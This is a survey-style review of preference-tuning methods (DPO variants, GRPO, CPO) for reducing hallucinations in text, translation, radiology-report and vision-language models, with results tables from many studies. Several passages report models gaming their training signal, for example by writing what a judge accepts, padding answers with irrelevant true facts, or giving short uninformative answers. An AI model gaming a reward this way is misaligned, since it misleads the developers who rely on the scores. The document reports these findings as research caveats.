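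They tested the method on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a far larger model than most in this field. On MMMU, a set of exam-style questions about images, the original model scored 70.2%, plain DPO 71.1%, SFT 71.8% and their method 74.6%. On MMBench, a similar test, plain DPO did not improve on the original model's 84.9%, while their method reached 89.6%. Their method also did best on image captioning, scored by similarity to human-written captions. A caption can resemble those and still mention an object that is not in the picture, so these scores alone do not show that the model hallucinates less.

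## Can preference pairs teach a model to state fewer false facts?

Yes, and the method works best when both answers in a pair come from the model itself. A fact checker decides which answer is more accurate, and DPO on such pairs has reduced false claims in most published experiments. Taking the chosen answers from a better-informed source can make the model less truthful. Much of the gain comes from leaving out doubtful claims, and some comes from better recall of facts the model already holds. There is little evidence that models learn new facts this way. Most of the experiments used open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and one set used 70 billion.

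### Pairs made by a fact checker

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that most later work follows. Llama-1, an open 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. It also answered six questions about each of 150 medical conditions, six times per question. GPT-3.5 then split every text into atomic claims, which the researchers scored either against Wikipedia or by Llama-1's own confidence in them.

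The Wikipedia version uses each text's FActScore. The confidence version needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, so "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" Llama-1 answers the question 20 times, and the researchers group matching answers. The claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group, so a group of 16 gives 0.8. This assumes that a model's answers are more likely to be correct when they are consistent. But as the paper describes it, the score doesn't depend on whether the largest group agrees with the claim. The claim that Yo-Yo Ma plays the flute would also score 0.8 if 16 of the 20 answers were "the cello".

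Two answers to the same prompt form a preference pair if their scores differ, and the higher-scoring one is the chosen answer. Ten biographies per person give up to 45 pairs, so 296 people give up to 13,320. The researchers ran SFT on all the sampled answers and then DPO on the pairs. The table shows the average number of correct and false claims per answer for Llama-2 7B, on people and conditions not in the training set.

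| Llama-2 7B | Biographies: correct | Biographies: false | Medical: correct | Medical: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat (Meta's own chat version) | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| DPO, Wikipedia scores | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| DPO, confidence scores | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

In the headline comparison, the Wikipedia version's share of false claims was 58% lower than Llama-2-Chat's on biographies (10.5% against 25.2%) and 40% lower on medical questions (21.7% against 36.4%). Part of that gap exists because Llama-2-Chat is a general assistant, while the tuned models had trained on these two tasks. When Tian and colleagues applied their method to Llama-2-Chat, its share of false claims fell by about a third on biographies and 13% on medical questions.

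FActScore both labelled the pairs and graded the results, so the models might have learned to score higher on it without becoming more accurate. To test this, the researchers paid people to check Llama-1's answers against Wikipedia. Accuracy by this measure rose from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical questions, so most of the improvement is evidently real. In the Wikipedia version, the number of correct claims also rose, so the improvement there didn't come from saying less. Tuning also changed the style. GPT-4 rated the tuned Llama-1 less conversational than the SFT model in 31 of 40 comparisons, and some biographies gave true facts out of chronological order.

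### When truer answers make a model less truthful

An obvious way to improve on this recipe is to improve the chosen answers. A model with retrieval writes more accurate biographies than one without it, so its answers should make good examples. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a pilot study with Llama-2 7B, using 500 names for training and 183 for testing. The pretrained model scored 39.1 on FActScore without retrieval and 55.4 with retrieved passages.

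DPO on the model's own better and worse biographies raised its score to 41.6 when it wrote from memory. DPO that preferred the retrieval-assisted biographies over the model's own lowered that score to 23.5. After training on the retrieval-assisted pairs, the average biography had 34.9 false claims, up from 22.0, and 12.7 correct ones, down from 14.4.

Lin and colleagues think the cause is unfamiliar knowledge, which may also be why SFT can encourage false statements. The retrieval-assisted biographies contain facts the model never learned, and in training it has to produce them without the retrieved passages. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) supports this account. It found that fine-tuning on facts the model knows well improved its accuracy, while fine-tuning on poorly stored facts made it miss questions it could otherwise answer.

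Unfamiliar facts are probably only part of the cause. SFT on the retrieval-assisted biographies gave a score of 35.7, compared with 37.9 for SFT on the model's own, so the unfamiliar text alone lowered the score by about two points. DPO lowered it far more. In the DPO pairs, the chosen answer always came from the model with retrieval and the rejected one from the model without it. DPO can widen the margin on such pairs through any feature that separates the two sources, such as detail or phrasing, even if that feature is unrelated to truth.

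Two later papers, *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Self-Memory Alignment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), make it possible to separate these explanations because they also report results for pairs in which both answers came from a different model. Each row of the table uses a different model and a different accuracy measure, so results should only be compared within a row.

| Accuracy after DPO (%) | Before | Both answers from the model itself | Both from another model | Chosen written with a document, rejected without |
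|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 39.1 | 41.6 | – | 23.5 |
| Gu and colleagues | 49.2 | 77.5 | 59.4 | 39.4 |
| Zhang, Zhang and colleagues | 48.2 | 58.3 | 49.1 | 18.2 |

Pairs from another model helped less than the model's own but did no harm on these measures, whereas mismatched pairs did harm every time. In Gu and colleagues' mismatched run, the model produced 2,224 sentences on the test questions, up from 937 before training, and both correct and false sentences increased. The training seems to have taught the model to give more detail without adding knowledge. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also tried an extreme case, with GPT-4's reference answers as the chosen answers and the model's own as the rejected ones. Accuracy fell from 48.2% to 5.4%, although the chosen answers were almost all correct. Matching the sources of the two answers therefore seems to matter more than making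 the chosen one as accurate as possible.

### Factuality alongside helpfulness

Lin and colleagues expanded their pilot into a full procedure called FLAME and applied it to Llama-2 70B. A model first sorts instructions by whether they call for facts. A request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon, for example, does not. In the SFT stage, the factual instructions are paired with answers that the pretrained model generated from memory after seeing five worked examples. The other instructions keep their human-written answers.

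The DPO stage mixes two sets of preference pairs, both sampled from the model. In one set, the model itself judges which answer follows the instruction better. The other set covers only factual instructions, and the preferred answer is the one with the highest share of supported claims, while the rejected answer is the one with the lowest. The researchers discarded a factual pair if its two answers differed much in how well they followed the instruction. This keeps the factual training from making the model less helpful.

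The table compares FLAME with the standard procedure, which uses human-written answers for SFT and only the instruction-following pairs for DPO. Alpaca Fact and FAVA are sets of varied factual questions.

| Llama-2 70B | Biographies: FActScore | Correct / false claims | Alpaca Fact: FActScore | FAVA: FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 44.7 | 21.1 / 26.8 | 38.6 | 54.4 |
| Standard SFT and DPO | 42.3 | 24.6 / 35.0 | 41.6 | 52.9 |
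| FLAME's SFT | 49.5 | 19.9 / 19.5 | 41.4 | 54.2 |
| FLAME's SFT and DPO | 47.9 | 25.9 / 28.5 | 48.7 | 58.9 |

Standard DPO made the model more helpful, winning 73% of comparisons with the SFT model, but it also added about eight false claims per biography. FLAME scored 5.6 points higher than the standard procedure on biographies and was about as helpful, winning 51% of comparisons. The biography gain came from the SFT stage, and FLAME's DPO reduced it by 1.6 points, but on the other two sets DPO provided most or all of the gain. The pretrained model, given five example biographies, scored 53.1, higher than any of the fine-tuned models, so FLAME mainly limits the damage that ordinary fine-tuning does.

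Length explains some of this. Standard DPO made answers to general instructions 64% longer than the SFT model's, and longer answers have more room for errors. Adding the factual pairs didn't change the length of those answers, but it made biographies 7% shorter than under standard DPO. For example, the standard DPO model wrote a detailed biography of the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew with many errors, and FLAME's was shorter.

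The judges in this study were partly independent of the systems that labelled the training pairs. GPT-4 Turbo graded helpfulness, while the model being trained had labelled the helpfulness pairs. Separate checkers labelled and graded factual accuracy, but both split answers into claims and looked them up, so they may miss the same errors.

### Masking the wrong sentences

A long answer usually mixes true and false sentences, but DPO labels the whole answer as chosen or rejected. Suppose the chosen answer has seven true sentences and three false ones, and the rejected answer has four true and six false. DPO then trains the model toward the three false sentences in the chosen answer and away from the four true ones in the rejected answer, which is the wrong direction for 7 of the 20 sentences.

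Mask-DPO removes those seven from the loss. Gu and colleagues sampled several answers per question and labelled every sentence with ANAH-v2, a model trained to spot hallucinated sentences. The answer with the largest share of correct sentences became the chosen one, and the answer with the smallest share became the rejected one. The loss is

L = − log σ(β (M⁺ − M⁻))

M⁺ = Σ log [π(sᵢ | x, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁) / π_ref(sᵢ | x, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)], over the correct sentences of the chosen answer

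M⁻ = the same sum, over the false sentences of the rejected answer

Here sᵢ is the i-th sentence. Without the mask, each sum would run over all sentences, and M⁺ − M⁻ would be the ordinary margin m. The masked sentences still appear in the context, after the vertical bar. So if a true sentence follows a false one, the model learns to write it after that false sentence, which is less useful than learning to write it after correct text.

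The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 8,046 questions and tested it on 177 others about different topics. They also tested it on 183 biographies, a task that was not in the training set. The "Tian recipe" in the table is their own rerun of that method on the same model.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Own test set: ANAH-v2 | Own test set: FActScore | Biographies: FActScore | Biographies: correct / false claims |
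|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.19% | 19.43% | 30.29% | 16.8 / 31.6 |
| Tian recipe | 56.83% | 22.67% | 37.97% | 15.9 / 24.0 |
| DPO with ANAH-v2 labels, no mask | 68.44% | 23.43% | – | – |
| Mask-DPO | 77.53% | 25.56% | 39.39% | 12.2 / 15.2 |

The measured improvement depends heavily on the judge. According to ANAH-v2, which also produced the training labels, the share of false sentences fell by 56%. According to FActScore, the share of false claims on the same questions fell by only 8%. ANAH-v2 counts sentences while FActScore counts atomic claims, and Wikipedia, which FActScore checks claims against, may cover these topics poorly. Even so, a gap this large suggests that the model partly learned to write what ANAH-v2 accepts. Masking improved on plain DPO by both measures.

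The biography result is a fairer test of accuracy, because it was scored only with FActScore and ANAH-v2 had not been trained on that task. False claims fell by half, but correct ones fell by 28%. The Tian recipe scored only 1.4 points lower and kept about four more correct facts per biography. It may be the better of the two for a reader who wants information as well as accuracy. The main comparison counts facts and doesn't measure helpfulness.

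### Correcting pairs that prefer a false answer

Ordinary preference data can reward false answers, because people and models often prefer a fluent, confident answer. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge who prefers "The capital of Australia is Sydney, its largest and most iconic city" to the plain "Canberra". The paper's method, F-DPO, corrects such pairs and gives more weight to pairs whose answers clearly differ in factual accuracy.

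Each answer gets a label h, which is 0 if the answer is factual and 1 if it contains a hallucination. The difference within a pair is

Δh = h⁻ − h⁺

where h⁺ belongs to the chosen answer and h⁻ to the rejected one. If Δh is −1, the chosen answer is the false one, and the method swaps the two. After this label flipping, Δh is 1 when only the rejected answer is false, and 0 when both answers have the same label. The loss then subtracts a fixed amount λ from the margin of the pairs with Δh = 1:

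L = − log σ(β (m − λ Δh))

With β = 0.1 and the paper's recommended λ = 100, a pair's weight in the gradient starts at almost 1, compared with 0.5 in plain DPO. It is still 0.99 at a margin of 53, where plain DPO's weight is close to 0, and it falls to 0.5 only when the margin reaches 100. The squeezing effect makes this risky for rejected answers that are already unlikely, but the measured results were mostly good.

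The training set had 45,000 pairs from a public collection, some of them synthetic. A language model made the synthetic pairs by rewriting a correct answer to include two or three subtle errors. GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels and graded the trained models' answers on a scale from 0 to 10. The hallucination rate is the share of answers that scored below 5.

On held-out questions from the same collection, F-DPO cut the hallucination rate of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, from 0.424 to 0.084, while plain DPO cut it to 0.302. Most of the difference came from the margin term, which alone brought the rate to 0.150, compared with 0.280 for flipping alone. F-DPO improved on the original model in six of seven cases and made Gemma-2-2B slightly worse. Plain DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven, which agrees with FLAME's finding that general preference data can add errors.

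These figures need more caution than most because the same model labelled the training data and graded the outputs. Its scores correlated well with human scores on a sample of outputs (r = 0.8), but the labels and grades could still share a bias on outputs outside that sample. The labelling instructions also told the model to mark vague or incomplete answers as hallucinated, so the training rewards completeness as well as truth.

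Results on other tests were mixed. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions, F-DPO raised Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate from a low 0.017 to 0.030 and lowered its helpfulness score from 8.21 to 8.00. On the held-out questions, its helpfulness had risen from 4.76 to 7.07. The model scored much lower on the held-out questions than on AlpacaEval before training, so it may have been failing on them for reasons other than a lack of knowledge, such as unfinished answers. If so, part of the fivefold improvement had little to do with factual accuracy.

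The best independent evidence comes from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, whose multiple-choice questions can be scored without a judge. F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on these questions from 50.0% to 58.5%, while plain DPO lowered it to 47.2%.

### Short questions with one right answer

Long answers are hard to score, and a model can improve its score by writing less. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues avoided both problems by training on short questions with a known answer, such as the year the first microwave quantum amplifier was built (1954). GPT-4 wrote 181,000 of these questions in Chinese from popular entries in an online encyclopedia. The model answered each training question eight times at a high temperature, and a second model call checked the answers against the known one. Each preference pair then contained a correct answer, marked as chosen, and an incorrect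 one.

The method rests on an observation about Baichuan1, a Chinese chat model. Its accuracy was much higher when the researchers counted a question as solved if any of eight varied answers was right. They take this as evidence that the model often fails to use knowledge it has. But when a question asks for a year or offers only a few options, one of eight answers could be right by luck, so the model probably has less unused knowledge than the higher accuracy suggests.

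The study also compared DPO with SFT and with two combinations of DPO and SFT. All runs used Baichuan1's own answers. The second column gives accuracy on new questions. The third gives the average change across that test and five others, which cover other kinds of factual questions and general skills. The last gives the win rate against the original model on general instructions.

| Training | Accuracy | Average change | Win rate |
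|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | – | 50.0% |
| SFT, one correct answer per question | 51.3% | +1.3 | 37.6% |
| SFT, all correct answers | 52.4% | +0.3 | 31.1% |
| DPO, 24,000 questions | 57.4% | +3.9 | 54.8% |
| DPO, all training questions | 58.3% | +5.0 | 64.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 54.7% | +4.0 | 54.5% |
| DPO with an added SFT term | 57.2% | +4.1 | 63.9% |

DPO clearly did better than SFT, even with far fewer questions, so the incorrect answers carry useful information. Running SFT first made the result worse. That step is usually recommended for answers from other sources, whereas these came from the model itself. The gain depends partly on the starting point. Qwen2-7B, which began at 56.3%, reached only 58.8% with the smaller set.

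Circular grading is less of a concern here than in the other studies because the Baichuan and Qwen models checked the training answers, while GPT-4 graded the final ones, and all of them were given the correct answers. GPT-4's grades matched human grades in 96% of cases. An answer of "I don't know" counted as wrong, so the model couldn't raise its accuracy by declining to answer.

### Fixed pairs against online reinforcement learning

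All of these methods build their pairs once, before training. As the model changes, the pairs show less and less of what it would now say. Online reinforcement learning keeps sampling new answers and scores them as training goes on. The common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

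Training makes answers with a positive Aᵢ more probable and those with a negative Aᵢ less probable. If two of eight answers get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, Aᵢ is about 1.7 for each of the two and about −0.6 for each of the others. A penalty usually keeps the model close to its reference model, as in the older method from which DPO derives.

The difficulty is the reward. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used VeriScore, a relative of FActScore that searches Google for evidence. It took about two minutes per answer, too slow for training, until they reduced this to under five seconds. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering, with the reward

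R = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × [1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0]

where F is the number of supported claims and T is the number of all claims. The first term measures precision, the second detail and the third relevance. They added 1 to T to avoid dividing by zero, but this also discourages very short answers. One correct claim earns 0.5, while 20 correct claims earn 0.95.

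For comparison, they trained the same model with DPO. They sampled ten answers per prompt and paired the two with the largest gap in precision, as long as their lengths differed by no more than 10%. The table gives averages over six sets of factual questions. The win rate is against the original model.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
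| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO on precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| SFT, then GRPO on precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| SFT, then GRPO on precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

DPO almost matched the main online model (the last row) in precision, but its answers were much less helpful, with a win rate 16.6 points lower. However, the online model was also rewarded for relevance, which was ignored when choosing the DPO pairs. GRPO trained on precision only is a fairer comparison, and it leads DPO by 1.9 points in precision and 5.7 in win rate. About two thirds of the 16.6-point gap therefore comes from the relevance reward, which a developer could also use to choose DPO pairs.

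A factual reward can make answers less relevant. The model trained for precision and detail had the best factual scores but the lowest win rate, because it filled its answers with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early run, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes stated that few details were available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, found a larger advantage for online training. Their reward is 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between the whole answer and a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. An answer with one error gets the same reward as one with ten, so padding an answer doesn't increase its reward. They compared this method with DPO and with a VeriScore reward on Qwen3-8B. The table averages false claims over biographies and a second set of long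 answers, and its last column shows the win rate on general instructions.

| Training | False claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7% |
| SFT | 60.9% | 55.7% |
| DPO, pairs chosen by VeriScore | 53.4% | 53.0% |
| Online, VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.2% |
| Online, yes-or-no reward | 37.5% | 53.9% |
| Online, general quality reward | 65.4% | 55.0% |

Online training with VeriScore lowered the rate of false claims by two and a half times as many percentage points as DPO, which used the same kind of factual score, but it also reduced helpfulness far more. The yes-or-no reward avoided most of that loss, but only when the penalty for diverging from the reference model was strong enough. With a weak penalty, the model earned its reward by giving short, uninformative answers.

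The comparison is somewhat unfair to DPO. As in the other study, the two answers in each DPO pair had to be nearly equal in length, which stops the model from learning to shorten its answers. The model with the yes-or-no reward had no such limit, and its biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6. Correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, while false ones fell from about 21 to 5. Its gain thus came mainly from leaving out doubtful claims, a strategy the DPO pairs discouraged.

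Both studies used different models to score the training answers and to grade the final ones, but the scoring and grading procedures were similar, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did not include a human check. It is unclear why DPO nearly matched online training in one study and fell well behind in the other. The base models and prompts differ, and SFT added 11 points of precision in the first study but almost nothing in the second. Online training probably has an advantage at equal reward, but its size is uncertain. It also needs more hardware. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used 16 high-end processors for DPO and 40 for GRPO, plus 32 to run the fact checker.

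Other work has changed what the online reward measures:

- *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) checks each sentence of the model's reasoning against evidence and adds a reward for a correct final answer.
- *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ties the reward to facts that the base model has already shown it can state, which removes the need for searches during training.

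By 2026, online methods had become standard baselines. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) proposes a generation method based on the model's confidence and compares it with online methods that use the VeriScore reward and the yes-or-no reward.

### New knowledge, or better use of old knowledge?

When a model generates both answers in a preference pair, the only new information is the judge's choice between them. That choice could teach the model a fact about a training topic, for instance if the model's answers vary between two birth years and the judge consistently favors one. It can't supply facts about the different people and topics in the test set, so improvement on those must come mainly from a change in which claims the model makes.

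Some of that change comes from leaving claims out. The yes-or-no reward left the number of correct claims in biographies almost unchanged, and Mask-DPO reduced it. When Chen, Asai and colleagues made their model answer every question, its accuracy rose only from 20.2% to 20.6% on questions about little-known subjects and from 48.2% to 48.8% on hard science questions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues retrained Qwen2-7B with the Tian recipe and with FLAME. Its accuracy on their short questions was 56.3% before retraining, 56.2% with the Tian recipe and 55.2% with FLAME. Those questions were in Chinese, which may have hidden some benefit, but the result suggests that training on long answers does little to improve recall of single facts.

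Omission explains only part of the improvement. In the original Tian experiments, correct claims per biography rose from 12.2 to 17.1, and Baichuan1's accuracy on the short questions rose by ten percentage points with unanswered questions counted as errors. Better recall is the most likely explanation. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and a wrong one 0.5 will output the wrong one under greedy decoding, and a small shift in probability is enough to make it output the right one.

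Gu and colleagues argue that training changes the model's internal knowledge. They sampled up to 256 answers per question and kept the one with the highest ANAH-v2 score. They reason that if training only made good answers more frequent, the original model should match the trained model given enough attempts.

| Answers sampled | 1 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8% | 73.4% | 76.9% | 81.0% |
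| After Mask-DPO | 70.7% | 89.8% | 92.8% | 94.1% |

The original model still scored lower, but the gap narrowed from 23 points to 13. With 16 attempts, it scored higher than the trained model did with one, so it could already produce answers of that quality. The score is the share of sentences that are correct, so a model can raise it by writing fewer or safer sentences, and that advantage would remain at any number of attempts. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that training gave the model new knowledge.

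A second experiment gives some support to a weaker version of the claim. Gu and colleagues used the model's own internal representations to split the training topics into those near and those far from the test topics. Training on the near half gave 73.4% and training on the far half gave 68.9%, while two random halves differed by half a point. When they measured distance with another model's representations, the difference shrank to less than a point. Training on one topic seems to affect how the model handles topics it stores nearby, perhaps because it learns to confuse them less often. That would be a real change inside the model, but it would affect only facts the model had already stored.

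## Does preference tuning keep a model faithful to an image, a source text or its list of tools?

Preference tuning often makes a model more faithful to its input, and the improvements tend to be larger than for false facts. It has reduced some kinds of unfaithful output by more than 90%. It has worked most clearly on narrow faults that a program can easily detect and that the rejected answers plainly contain. Staying faithful to the input is also easier than avoiding false facts, because the input already holds what the model needs for a correct answer. The usual drawbacks are that the model says less or gets slightly worse at other tasks. Most of the experiments used open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

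### Calls to tools that are not available

Many models can use tools, such as a search engine or a Python interpreter, by writing a request in a fixed format that the surrounding software carries out. Developers list the available tools in the system message, the instructions that come before the user's prompt. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on an open model with 31.6 billion parameters, defines a hallucinated tool call as any attempt to call a tool when the system message lists none. Software can detect such a call from its format, without checking whether the model's answer is right.

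To train against these calls, NVIDIA took 1,000 mathematics problems and 1,000 multiple-choice science questions and sampled 32 solutions to each from the model itself. This gave about 50,000 preference examples of three kinds:

- With no tools declared, correct solutions were preferred to incorrect ones.
- With tools declared, the same rule applied.
- With no tools declared, any solution that called a tool counted as rejected.

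Training ran for only 50 steps with batches of 128, so it used at most 6,400 examples. The loss combined DPO with a small SFT term and a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

| Test without tools | Hallucinated calls before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.33% | 0.7% | 65.15% | 69.19% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.25% | 0% | 80.88% | 84.58% |

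Fewer stray calls can't explain all of the gain in accuracy. On AIME, only 1.25% of solutions had contained one, but accuracy rose by 3.7 points. Most of that rise probably came from the pairs in which the correct solution was the preferred one.

NVIDIA gives no results for DPO on tests where tools are available. DPO may have made the model more reluctant to use tools in general, although the second kind of example should discourage this. The definition also leaves out mistakes such as calling a real tool with invented arguments. NVIDIA did not use DPO to train the released model, because reinforcement learning had already achieved comparable results.

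### Earlier examinations that the model never saw

Radiologists often compare a chest X-ray with the patient's earlier ones, so their reports contain many phrases such as "has worsened" and "unchanged". A vision-language model trained on these reports learns to write such phrases even when it receives only one image. An invented comparison can mislead a doctor. It can also replace useful information, since a reader can't tell from "cardiac size is unchanged" whether the heart is enlarged.

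Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, fine-tuned a model built around the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The rejected answers were 19,806 real reports that probably mentioned an earlier examination. GPT-4 edited the same reports to produce the chosen answers. For example, it changed "Consolidation has worsened" to "Consolidation is present". It also marked for deletion any line that gave no information about the current image. People had written the rejected reports, but the model had trained on the same collection, so it was already likely to write this way.

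The two reports in a pair share most of their lines, so the researchers multiplied the log-probabilities of the unedited lines by a weight γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 this is ordinary DPO, and at γ = 0 only the edited lines count, much as Mask-DPO later counted only some sentences. In the results table, RadCliQ is an automatic score designed to reflect radiologists' judgement of a report, and lower is better. The last column comes from an expert review of 33 cases.

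| Training | Lines per report that mention an earlier examination | RadCliQ | Reports with a serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 1.38 | 64% |
| SFT on the edited reports | 1.28 | 1.00 | 61% |
| DPO, γ = 1 | 0.42 | 1.28 | 64% |
| DPO, γ = 0.5 | 0.28 | 1.36 | 85% |
| DPO, γ = 0 | 0.39 | 1.32 | 70% |

SFT on the edited reports hardly reduced the invented comparisons, so DPO's reduction came from training on the rejected reports as well. SFT may have had little effect because GPT-4 removed only about 60% of the references to earlier examinations, and SFT trains the model to imitate the rest. In DPO, the remaining references appear in both the preferred and the rejected report, so their effects largely cancel. However, SFT improved overall accuracy much more than DPO did, and the study didn't combine the two.

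The setting that removed the most comparisons, γ = 0.5, also led to the most reports with serious errors. Experts found such errors in 28 of the 33 reports, compared with 21 before training. Chance may explain part of this, as there is no obvious reason why a middle value should do worse than both extremes. Even the best versions made serious errors in more than 60% of reports, because the training targeted a single fault.

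The automatic count is based on 43 word fragments, such as "unchanged" and "previous", so a model could lower it just by changing its vocabulary. But the experts, who counted by reading the reports, also found a drop, from 0.97 lines per report to between 0.30 and 0.52.

### Translations that lose the source

A translation should mean the same as its source, so it can be checked against the source in a similarly direct way. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) tried to reduce severe failures, where the translation has little to do with the original sentence. They started with ALMA-7B-R, a strong translation model built on Llama 2.

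Such failures are rare, so the researchers had the model translate English news sentences into five languages, 27 million sentences in total. They then scored each translation with BLASER 2.0-QE, a program that rates from 1 to 5 how similar two sentences in different languages are in meaning. Translations that scored 2.5 or less became the rejected answers. Native speakers confirmed severe errors in 97% of a set of these translations into Chinese and 87% of a set into German. The model then produced 40 new translations of each mistranslated sentence, and a second similarity program picked the one closest to the source as the chosen answer. This gave about 16,600 pairs in which both answers came from the model.

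The loss, contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), drops DPO's reference model and adds an SFT term:

L = − log σ(β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π(y⁻ | x)]) − log π(y⁺ | x)

Tang and colleagues also adjusted the preference term for the difference in quality between the two translations, which helped slightly. On new sentences, the average hallucination rate fell by 96%, from 0.127% to 0.005%. COMET, an automatic score for general translation quality, fell from 81.8 to 80.8. When they mixed in the preference data originally used to train ALMA, the score recovered to 81.6 and the hallucination rate stayed at 0.005%. The average hallucination rate also fell for French, Italian and Spanish, which were not in the new training data, from 0.273% to 0.030%.

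A further experiment separated the two parts of the loss. The table shows how many translations were hallucinated in a set of nearly half a million sentences.

| Target language | Before | Preference term only | SFT term only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 202 | 10 | 216 | 7 |
| German | 47 | 5 | 124 | 1 |
| Icelandic | 384 | 72 | 441 | 37 |
| Russian | 186 | 83,836 | 127 | 2 |
| Chinese | 2,178 | 174 | 931 | 73 |

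The preference term alone worked well in four languages, but in Russian it turned more than one in six translations into hallucinations. This is probably because training lowered the probability of the chosen translations as well as the rejected ones, as can happen in DPO. The SFT term prevents that, but without rejected translations it made results worse in three of the five languages.

The same detector selected the training pairs and graded the results, which could exaggerate the improvement. A separate detector for repeated phrases also showed a reduction. It suits this model because 58% to 86% of the original hallucinations, depending on the language, were repetitive, so much of the improvement was a reduction in repetition. Milder errors fell less. With a cut-off that flags more translations, the rate fell by 75%, from 1.067% to 0.271%.

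Even simpler checks can be enough. In *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data*, Vajda, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja trained a 9-billion-parameter model to translate from English into Slovene. They rejected translations that were in the wrong language, were less than half as long as the source, or had an unwanted introduction such as "Slovene translation:". Pairs with these errors made up 45% of the preference data, and the rest were based on differences in COMET scores. After DPO, the share of Wikipedia translations with a language or formatting error fell from 12% to 0.8%. General quality also improved, probably because the COMET pairs targeted it directly.

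### Objects that are not in the picture

A vision-language model turns an image into a series of vectors, and its language model then writes text based on those vectors and the prompt. Object hallucination occurs when the text mentions an object that isn't in the image. One cause is language bias. Kitchens and sinks often appear together in training text, so a model that has written "kitchen" may then write "sink" even if the image doesn't show one.

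In *HII-DPO*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) masked objects in photographs and asked models to describe the rest. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023 that most of this research uses, still mentioned the hidden object in 68.6% of its descriptions. When asked whether the object was visible, it answered yes 52.2% of the time. The researchers selected images that misled several models, so the rates on ordinary photographs would be much lower.

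Ordinary DPO may not correct this bias. Both answers in a pair belong to the same image, so the model can learn to tell them apart from the text alone. For instance, if the rejected descriptions tend to be longer, training can teach the model to write shorter ones. It would then mention fewer absent objects without using the image any more than before. *PaMi-VDPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern about video, where a model may learn the style of the preferred answers and ignore what the clip shows.

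The usual test is AMBER, a set of 1,004 images labelled with the objects they contain. Its hallucination rate is the share of a model's descriptions that mention at least one object that isn't in the image. Its coverage is the share of labelled objects that the descriptions mention. A fall in both suggests that the model avoids some errors by saying less.

### Pairs that change the image

Another kind of preference pair keeps the answer the same and changes the image. Yang, Guo and colleagues trace this idea to mDPO, a method from 2024. If v is the original image, v′ an altered one and y a good description of v, the margin is

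m = log [π(y | x, v) / π_ref(y | x, v)] − log [π(y | x, v′) / π_ref(y | x, v′)]

A change that makes y more likely regardless of the image raises both terms equally, so the margin stays the same. The margin can grow only if the probability of y depends more on the image.

The drawback is that training can widen the margin by making y less likely for the altered image, even where y is still mostly true. If only the sink has been removed, the sentences about the stove and the window are still correct, but training makes them less likely too. Yang, Guo and colleagues measured this by adding such pairs to the training data of SENTINEL, an existing method. The hallucination rate on AMBER fell from 14.6% to 6.7%, but accuracy also fell, from 78.4% to 77.0% on VQAv2, a test of general questions about images, and from 69.2% to 67.9% on science questions with images. The researchers think the model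 became too cautious and lost some useful background knowledge.

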